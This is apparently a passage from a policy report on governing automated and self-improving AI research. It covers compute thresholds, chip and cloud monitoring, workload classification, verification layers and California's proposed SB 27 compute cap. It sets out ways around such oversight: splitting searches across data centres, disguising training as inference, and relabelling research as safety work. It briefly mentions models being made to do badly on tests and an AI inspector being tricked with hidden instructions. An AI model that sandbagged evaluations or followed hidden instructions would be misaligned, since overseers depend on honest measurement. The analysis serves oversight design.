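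The search has used as much compute as a model at the European threshold, but each model it trained used only a ten-thousandth of that. This is a hundredth of the 10^23 operations treated as a sign of a general-purpose model. All the laws count compute separately for each model, so none of these models comes near a threshold.

Counting later modifications would help only a little. Suppose the 10,000 candidates come in 100 generations of 100, and each new model continues training from its parent's weights. The winner's total then includes the compute used on its whole lineage, which is 100 × 10^21 = 10^23 FLOP. The other 99% of the search's compute went into models that were discarded. Those models' results guided the search, but that compute arguably did not contribute "directly" to the winner's parameters. If every candidate starts from scratch, the winner's total is only its own 10^21 FLOP.

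The search is also easier to spread across locations than a single large training run. Ten thousand chips training one model must exchange data constantly, so they usually sit together. In the example, each candidate would occupy one chip for about 12 days, so the company could use chips in several countries. But the company must wait for one generation's scores before it breeds the next, so a search with many generations would take much longer than 12 days unless it put more chips on each candidate.

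### What real runs cost

Most published runs are closer to the low-compute version of the example. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. That would buy about 7 billion tokens at $3 per million, a common price for input to a strong commercial model at the time. The model's size is not public, but if it had 100 billion active parameters, as in the example, the run would have used about 1.5×10^21 FLOP.

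The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 rounds but used 15 times more compute than the low-compute search. Scoring accounts for the difference, because an agent reads a lot of code while it attempts its test problems. The run used roughly 90 million tokens per round. Its total compute is still thousands of times below any threshold for frontier models.

Andrej Karpathy's 2026 research loop uses even less compute. It does train a model for each candidate, but each experiment runs for five minutes on a single chip, and about a hundred fit into a night. At 10^15 operations a second, one experiment uses at most 3×10^17 FLOP, and a night of experiments uses at most about 3×10^19.

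AlphaEvolve's most demanding searches could come much closer to the high-compute case. The system can use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate. If those were hours on an AI chip at full speed, each test would take 3.6×10^20 FLOP, and testing 3,000 candidates would take about 10^24 FLOP. This is an upper estimate, because many scoring programs run on ordinary processors, which are far slower. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for such searches, so outsiders cannot tell whether any search has reached 10^25 FLOP.

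Lowering the threshold to 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the European figure for general-purpose models, would cover many academic groups that train small language models for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. It would still miss the Darwin Gödel Machine, which trained no models. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of regulation, partly to protect privacy. High thresholds benefit university research, but they also miss expensive searches inside companies, which is a more serious omission. To cover those searches, a law would have to add up compute across a whole research programme.

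### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

Even for ordinary training runs, a fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, a model that would have needed 1.8×10^25 FLOP needs only 9×10^24 and falls below the European threshold with the same abilities.

Researchers disagree about how fast training is becoming more efficient. In an influential 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small models of up to 29 million parameters, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the older method needed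 to do equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested made training small models less than ten times more efficient.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, and it grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolate these results to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the level their trend for notable models reaches in 2023, and estimate a gain of 352 times from the switch to early transformers. With the other improvements included, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over the whole period, multiplying by about 2.1 each year. They acknowledge that this is a long extrapolation from small experiments, and a modest error in the LSTM trend would change the result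 considerably.

Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost more to run. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 estimate, a factor of three each year, is higher than theirs.

Either rate is fast enough to matter for legislation. About three years have passed since Biden's order set the 10^26 figure. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.1 a year, training that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 10^25 now. If it falls by a factor of three, the same training would need about 3×10^24. Mowshowitz lists AB 1's cut from 10^26 to 10^25 among the bill's main changes. On the slower estimate, the new threshold is roughly equivalent to the 2023 one, but on the faster estimate it would have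 to be three times lower to match. The comparison is rough because neither rate was measured over these particular years, but it suggests that AB 1 is closer to an overdue correction than to a large expansion.

Rising spending on compute has the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer whose models now use a tenth of the threshold amount would cross it in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies over time, including some far behind the frontier, while missing models that reach a dangerous level with less compute.

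The finding about scale gives some reassurance about small groups, because if the largest gains appear only at large budgets, a university gets less out of algorithmic progress than a company does. It also limits the evolutionary search in the example, since a search that scores training methods on small models may reject one that would help only in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues say that such methods could exist. The developers who can best exploit the threshold's erosion are companies with large budgets that train just below it, and a regulator would particularly want to know about them.

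### A filter for developers

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they were never meant to measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" but still consider it the best available first filter, because it correlates with what models can do, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. They propose that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, such as tests of the model, and that precautions should then be based on the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as separate tools that cannot replace one another.

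This answers much of the criticism, because the filter can work without every dangerous experiment crossing the threshold by itself. A company that runs the 10^25 FLOP search in the example has almost certainly trained a frontier model as well, so the threshold has already identified the company, and a regulator could then ask about its other research.

Laws often use training-compute thresholds for more than identifying which companies to regulate. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that applies to its frontier models, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The threshold therefore determines both which companies are covered and which of their models the framework must cover. A small model produced by evolutionary search at a covered company falls outside this requirement.

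The same flaw does more damage in SB 27. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill applies to developers that have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. These developers would have to wait a set period before using a new frontier model to automate their own research. Models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt, so developers could use them for this immediately.

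Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but this exemption is their first objection. They think a newly trained model below the threshold can probably already outperform the larger, months-old models that the waiting period would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. If the duty covered every model such a developer used for AI research, the threshold would still exempt small companies, and the developer would gain nothing by training a model just below it.

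A filter also needs regular adjustment, and California has made that difficult. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the threshold. The final law only allows the Department of Technology to recommend a new definition to the legislature, as MultiState reports. Legislators did foresee the problem, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. If AB 1 passes, it would lower the threshold, but by the slower of the two estimates the new threshold would lose half its value in about eleven months.

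## Monitoring chips, cloud customers and workloads

A compute threshold relies on developers to report their own totals. To check a total, or to find a developer that reported nothing, a government has to know who holds AI chips, who rents them and what the chips are used for. Collecting this information is called compute monitoring. The United States already tracks many chip sales and exports to keep advanced chips from China, but it knows far less about how chips are used after installation. Information about use is more important for overseeing self-improving research, because the companies that do most of this research own or rent their chips openly.

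### Sales records and chip locations

The earliest record of who owns a chip comes from its sale, because the chipmaker knows the buyer. A company that needs an export licence must also tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, where the chips are going and who will use them. Neither record shows where a chip goes if the buyer quietly resells it. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

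In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends a registry of AI chips, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security would build from chipmakers' customer records. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement of the rules for chip factories, and cloud rental. A registry would help against smugglers and front companies, but it wouldn't affect sales and rentals that the government allows.

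Registry entries also go out of date when chips move, so Congress is considering checks on where they are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but to make it seem nearer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and answer from somewhere closer to the server. The check gives only a rough location and doesn't work when the chip is switched off.

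The Chip Security Act, part of the annual defence bill, would require some kind of check against diversion. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

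The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. The department could choose the mechanism, and "periodic on-site audits" would count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first, so inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. A bigger gap for self-improving research is that the committee's text covers only chips that go to a foreign country or move within one, so it would require no verification from a company that automates its research in Texas.

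### Customers who rent

A location check also misses chips that are where they should be but are used remotely by someone elsewhere. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service. BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that its export controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

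A new rule narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access closer to the existing limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the rule applies to the chips, not to the rental contract. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will serve a data centre providing significant compute to certain customers. The rule covers customers headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The duty also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

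Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so details may change. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The defence bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. That would make the policy harder for a later administration to drop.

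To comply, a cloud provider must run what banks call know-your-customer checks to find out who a customer is, who ultimately owns it and how much compute it uses. The chip supplier must ask the provider the same questions. Front companies can defeat these checks. A supplier who was honestly deceived lacks "knowledge", but under US export law someone who ignores warning signs can still be held to have it.

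Nvidia has started to police its own customers. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported that the company warned them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's overseas cloud partners and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300 chips. That price gives many people a reason to get around the checks.

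The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to around 760 H100s. At full speed, they would take five months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for the most capable models, and about two minutes to perform the 10^20 FLOP used in the previous section's small evolutionary search.

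The rule therefore does not cover small-scale self-improvement research, whatever the customer's nationality. It may also miss larger evolutionary searches, because BIS adds up capacity only within one data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A search is easy to split among unconnected data centres, so it could stay below the threshold in each. The rule also depends on who the customer is, so an American company could rent any number of chips to automate its research without triggering it.

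### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means identifying the kind of work a chip is doing. The simplest evidence is its electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference requests arrive at different times, which evens out the total. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that operators running training could fit only about 3% more load under the same power limit because the peaks coincide, compared with 21% for inference.

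Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how well this works on a single Nvidia H200. He put a sensor around the power supply and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 17 open language models and 25 non-AI jobs. His classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the part of each step when the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

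That is a strong result for one chip in a laboratory, but 97% accuracy is less useful for detecting rare activity. Suppose that 100 chips in a data centre of 10,000 are secretly being used for training, the rest are running inference, and the classifier gets 97% of each group right. It would flag 97 training chips and 297 inference chips, so about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Repeated measurements would remove some of the errors, but an unusual inference job that resembles training in one measurement will probably resemble it in the next.

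A sensor on every chip would be expensive, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines the harder problem of detecting training from a single meter for the whole building. It models the load as one dominant training run plus smaller training and fine-tuning runs, and compares this with a building where inference has replaced the dominant run. Training repeats the same cycle of work, so its power draw rises and falls at regular intervals. The smaller runs fluctuate in the same frequency range, which makes the dominant run harder to detect.

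Monitors can also use readings that software already collects. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that uses such readings to detect training on individual machines. It could help catch a developer that splits a training run among several cloud providers, if someone combines the providers' results. But the operator controls the software, and Gargiulo points out that readings from the chip itself can be faked or replayed. A physical sensor is harder to fool this way.

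An operator could still disguise the work. The 97% figure comes from undisguised recordings, and Gargiulo recorded another 680 traces using four methods of making training look like inference. IFP considers it an open question whether power monitoring would work against deliberate deception, but expects that deception would often reduce the useful work a chip does, because the chip would spend time imitating another job.

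### Could a monitor recognise an evolutionary search?

Power readings alone probably cannot distinguish an evolutionary search from a customer's coding agent. Systems such as AlphaEvolve use their language model only for inference, as coding agents do. A coding agent reads a program, proposes a change, runs a test and tries again, much as an evolutionary search does. Both produce long stretches of inference with breaks for testing, and the testing may run on ordinary processors that nobody monitors.

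If each candidate is a new way to train a model, scoring it involves training, which a classifier on each chip could detect. But the classifier would find thousands of small training runs, and a busy machine-learning department produces the same pattern. A power meter for the whole building would do worse, because the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for a dominant run and treats small ones as background, and this kind of search consists entirely of small runs.

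The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Chan and colleagues describe how newer models learn mathematics and coding by generating attempts, which is inference, and finding out which ones succeed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may no longer have distinct signatures. It adds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute, which leaves most evolutionary search without a proposed set of rules.

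The model's logs are a better place to look. An evolutionary search sends the model thousands of prompts that contain earlier programs and their scores, and the company that runs the model could recognise this pattern if it kept and examined the prompts. This might work for an outside customer. When a frontier developer searches with its own model, it is both the provider and the customer, so outsiders would need access to its records to detect the search.

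Even complete logs may not show a search's purpose. The search that improved Google's scheduler and a search for a better training method can use the same model and loop. An inspector can usually tell them apart by reading the scoring program, but a faster chip routine helps both to serve customers and to train the next model. IFP gives the similar example of a rule that would permit reinforcement learning only if it aims to make models safer, and says compliance may be impossible to verify in principle.

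### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining several verification methods because each one can be circumvented. A verifier would have two tasks. It must check that the work an operator declares is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Six largely independent layers would cover these tasks, and each could in principle verify compliance by itself.

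| Layer | What it could establish | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, model and data a chip used | Some chips can already report on their software | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Early design | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
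| Power meters and other sensors, with re-run samples | Whether declared jobs are genuine and account for all the compute | Laboratory tests | Needs a trusted computer cluster and good estimates of each job's power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Ready to set up | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in a company's account | Ready to set up | People may lie successfully |
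| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and secret projects | Already practised in other fields | Third parties cannot easily check it |

When a chip starts, it checks that its software is approved. It can then use a secret key to sign a statement about the code it is running, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip. Nvidia's Confidential Computing already offers a limited version of this. But to verify a rule on evolutionary search, the chip would need to record whole workloads, and somebody would need to analyse the records. The system also fails if the manufacturer built in a back door or an attacker extracts the secret key.

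In the layer with sensors, an operator declares its jobs and stores enough information to repeat them. The verifier picks some at random, re-runs them on a cluster that both sides trust and compares the results. If a share *f* of the declared jobs is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false job is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Re-running 300 jobs gives a 95% chance if 1% of the declared jobs are false, but only a 0.3% chance if one in 100,000 is. Power meters then show whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity the chips used.

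The calculation shows why the scheme suits large violations. Baker and colleagues limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The previous section's 10^25 FLOP search would be near the lower end of that range, since it would occupy 2,000 chips for about two months. By the earlier estimate, a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would occupy the same number of chips for less than 15 minutes, which no power meter could distinguish from measurement error.

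Inspectors could support several layers of monitoring by visiting data centres to count chips, read serial numbers and examine the seals on sensors. However, they can't see what the chips are computing, and they can visit only buildings they know about. To find hidden sites, IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies use satellite images, infrared sensing, intercepted communications and supply-chain records, much as they already do to track nuclear material.

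Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. More than a year later, IFP still judged none of the verification technologies mature. A government that needed assurance this winter would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

### The Institute for Progress programme

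IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Its main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. The consortium would decide what verifiers must be able to check and by when, then give grants to teams building the tools. IFP thinks government leadership is important because rival companies may not cooperate without it, but concedes that it could make other countries trust the results less.

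Companies would also donate test hardware to the consortium, and researchers would be free to tamper with it. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. Few universities can afford to buy such equipment, let alone damage it deliberately in tests.

Some prizes would go to anyone who solves a well-defined problem, such as classifying workloads when the operator is trying to cheat. A larger contest would give each team a cluster of less than a megawatt and have the teams make mock agreements, such as to run inference but no pretraining. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest is the most useful part of the plan, because the existing accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well classification would work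 against an opponent with money at stake. IFP admits that no contest would match what a major state's intelligence service could do.

A pilot data centre would then combine the parts, with the aim of producing a complete design that can run frontier workloads at a reasonable cost while outsiders verify them. Intelligence agencies would look for ways around the verification. IFP expects the design to take a series of prototypes. It would keep the pilot separate from a planned high-security facility for model weights, because verification equipment can give attackers another way in.

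The programme would be useful even if nobody limits self-improving research, since companies could use the same tools to prove other things about their models. But most of the proposed tests concern broad categories such as training and inference. Unless the consortium adds a harder target, such as distinguishing an automated research loop from a customer's coding agents, it could meet its targets and still leave self-improving research unmonitored.

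### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Companies have good reason to worry that monitoring will expose trade secrets. A record detailed enough to reveal an evolutionary search would also reveal the scoring program and the winning algorithm, and cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft compete with some of their own customers. Spies could also use outside power sensors, which need no cooperation from the operator.

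One reply is to collect less data. Gargiulo found that the useful signal from AI work lies mostly below 20 kilohertz, so a meter taking 40,000 readings a second would capture most of it while collecting a 250th of the data he recorded. Another reply is to keep the data inside the building and release only a conclusion. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read a company's confidential records, report whether the company had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of them. The operator might trick such an inspector with hidden instructions, and IFP expects a continuing contest between operators and inspectors. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for an inspector, but they still require far too much computing for frontier models.

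State surveillance is a more serious objection, because a government that can see every large computation can also learn what its critics and competitors are doing. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to very large projects, have both sides examine the monitoring devices, and require several parties to approve any use of the hardware for enforcement. The approval requirement matters if a chip that reports its location can also be switched off remotely. These protections seem workable between two states that distrust each other, but they are weaker within one country, where the same government may write the rules, run the monitors and investigate the whistleblowers.

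Limiting the scheme to thousands of chips also exempts almost all university research. Export controls are more likely to affect scientific work. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded users with a US headquarters or parent company. A university in São Paulo that wants chips for climate models may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American company's office in the same city does not need.

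## Capping the compute spent on self-improvement

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use to build better AI, whether or not anyone had shown that a particular project was dangerous. Monitoring can show what a company does with its chips, but it doesn't limit the work. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

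### What SB 27 would require

The bill would cover any company with a model above 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion a year in frontier research spending. Becker expects five laboratories to meet both conditions. Lifland and colleagues point out that only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A company might therefore escape the cap by shifting research to smaller models.

Every month, each covered developer would publish how it divides its compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also describe what the developer's frontier models can do and include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Outsiders currently lack most of this information. But the bill requires independent verification only from 1 October 2028, and the regulator could not conduct audits before then.

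The bill's cap would start on 1 April 2027, 18 months before verification begins. It would limit the percentage of compute that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet give the percentage.

A waiting period, also of unspecified length, would take effect on the same date. Each time a developer changed a frontier model's weights, it would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research. In the meantime, it could train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work, but it could not use the model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. The developer therefore could not have a new model propose edits in its own search for better training methods, although a customer could immediately use the model for the same kind of search.

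Lifland and colleagues think this definition is good but may be too vague to enforce. "Materially" has the same weakness as "meaningfully" in the definition of RSI discussed earlier.

The April date is ambitious because California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. To start sooner, this bill would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. It would also need the signature of the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra.

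The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027, it could also require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on risk mitigation, and it could limit the rate of progress in other ways. Mowshowitz says these powers could extend to speed limits or an absolute limit on capabilities.

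A speed limit would restrict how much models improve in a given period, however a company labels its research. To enforce it, the state would need a good measure of improvement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a combined index of benchmarks, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A company that disguised its research would still have to explain a model that scored too high, but it would also have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests.

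The office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before using these powers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a news summary prepared with AI assistance. Companies could then challenge the findings in court. This is a sensible check on a powerful office, but it would make quarterly adjustments harder.

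Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, by seeking court orders and fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too, and it contains no criminal penalties.

### A company under a 20% cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how a company might divide its compute with and without a limit. Without a limit, research that makes models more capable takes 66%, including 2% that serves customers but also yields training material. With a limit, such research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The table uses these figures and fills in the rest of the capped company's budget with plausible numbers. The last column shows a hypothetical case of cheating.

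| Use of compute | No cap | 20% cap, as reported | 20% cap, with disguised research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 66% | 20% | 40% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 39% |
| Safety research | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If the company has a million chips, the cap moves 460,000 of them out of capabilities research: 320,000 to serving customers, 80,000 to safety research and 60,000 to safeguards. The company keeps using the chips and earning money from them, which makes a cap easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

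Whether the capped company exceeds the limit depends on how it counts compute. Dean and Larsen count the hours that chips are available, but under SB 27, developers count operations and each chooses how to measure them. Idle chips perform no operations, so if all the chips are equally fast, the company's research share is 20 out of 93, or 21.5%, which is over the limit.

Lifland and colleagues object that a developer with several kinds of chip could choose the counting method and the assignment of chips that give the lowest research share. Suppose two kinds of chip are equally useful for research, but one has twice the official speed. A company that counts compute by official speed could do its research on the slower-rated kind, using 30% of its chips, and run everything else on the faster-rated kind. It would then report a research share of only 18%.

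A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows. Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for investment and chips together imply that total compute grows 3.75-fold each year. At that rate, a company that stayed within the cap would regain its original amount of research compute in about eleven months. The quarterly reviews could prevent this only if the state kept lowering the cap.

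### How a company could relabel an evolutionary search

The scoring program determines the purpose of an evolutionary search, which makes that purpose easy to misrepresent. A company looking for a better way to train its models could add a test for reward hacking to the program and call the search safety research. The claim might be partly true, since AIDE² reduced reward hacking while improving its agent's research performance.

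A company could also disguise its own research as service to a customer. A start-up could rent the company's newest model, run the search and license the winning method back to the company. Lifland and colleagues warn that, under SB 27, start-ups could use frontier developers' models for AI research without a waiting period, and that this use would not count towards the developers' caps. They worry mainly that the results would get back to the developers.

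In the table's last column, the company passes off 8% of its compute as safety research and 12% as customer service. Its report is identical to an honest company's, but its real research share is 40%, twice the limit. It would also appear to meet a 10% minimum for safety research while spending only 4%.

Dean and Larsen propose to count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This would stop labs from avoiding the cap by labelling capabilities work as safety research. It would also penalise real safety work, much of which makes models more capable and would have to compete with ordinary research for the 20%.

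In their scheme, a company would log every job with its owner, code, data, chips and any further jobs it started. AI systems and people would classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the classifications. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. In the example, two-thirds of the reported safety compute is really used for evolutionary searches, so about 20 of 30 sampled safety projects would be such searches. The auditor would only have to recognise them from their descriptions, which is much easier than finding them in a power reading.

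Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They are especially concerned about outside compute and misclassified research because both can distort the figures without anyone lying. For example, a team that needs more chips will naturally describe its project in the way that gets them.

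Auditors would find it harder to check customers' use of the model. Some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping their prompts, so its logs would record how much text the model had processed but not its content. Someone would have to inspect customers' work to find the start-up's search, and a university group running an evolutionary search on a rented model would look much the same. SB 27 exempts universities, but an attempt to close this gap could still put university research under surveillance.

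The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues deals with false safety claims more neatly. It sets minimum shares, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety. If the company hid a search for better training methods there, it would have to give the winning method to its rivals. Publication would be good for open science, but it would also spread any dangerous method that a company carelessly included in the safety share, and the proposal would not address the start-up.

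The fines may be too small to deter cheating. At $2 per chip-hour, the 200,000 chips used for disguised research in the example would cost $9.6 million a day to rent, while the fine for a single violation could be as low as $1 million a day. Deterrence would therefore depend mostly on the revenue percentage, which legislators have not yet set.

### Would a cap slow progress?

The answer depends partly on how quickly research becomes harder. Economists describe this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a given amount of compute can do.

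The value of *r* becomes important once AI does the research, because better software then lets the same chips run a larger research workforce. If that workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time stays constant when *r* is 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at 1.9 it takes 28% less, so progress accelerates. If *r* were 0.8, each doubling would take 19% more time and progress would slow.

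A cap does not change *r*. In this simple model, cutting research compute by a factor of 3.3 makes every doubling take 3.3 times as long. Progress that would have taken six months would take about 20 months, but it would still accelerate if *r* were above 1. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a smaller workforce duplicates less of its own work and the company's total compute would keep growing.

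The model also leaves out experiments. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a larger workforce is less useful if everyone is waiting for chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how far a company will replace one input with another when their relative price changes. Enough additional researchers can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the output.

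Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. Their basic model gave a σ of about 2.6, which implies that researchers can readily replace compute. Their second model assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and gave a σ close to zero, which implies that researchers can barely replace compute. The estimate therefore depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

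Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains in training efficiency grew with scale, which gives some support to the second model. If that model is right, a cap would be powerful because no number of clever agents could make up for the missing experiments. But the same bottleneck would make an intelligence explosion from software alone unlikely, so there would be less need for the cap.

A cap would be easier to get around if researchers can substitute for compute. Each new model does more research per chip, so a company could use better agents to make up for some of the lost experiments. This is the best argument for combining the cap with a waiting period. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow progress immediately, and the waiting period to be more useful once AI has taken over the research.

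The August proposal suggested a wait of perhaps nine months before a company could use a new model to help build its successors. While models improve slowly, the wait would barely slow a company's research, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest. If models improved every week, the company would be doing its research with a model many generations out of date. Each round of the feedback loop would take at least nine months.

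The exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP already undermines the waiting period and might also weaken the cap. If the exemption covered an evolutionary search that trained thousands of small models, SB 27 would not cap the kind of research that might produce the next large gain in efficiency.

Delaying only large training runs would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies would keep finding better algorithms during the delay and build up a "software overhang". Once the state allowed large runs again, companies could use all these algorithms at once and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Rivals could also steal the algorithms before then. This argument applies particularly well to evolutionary search, whose product is often a short piece of code.

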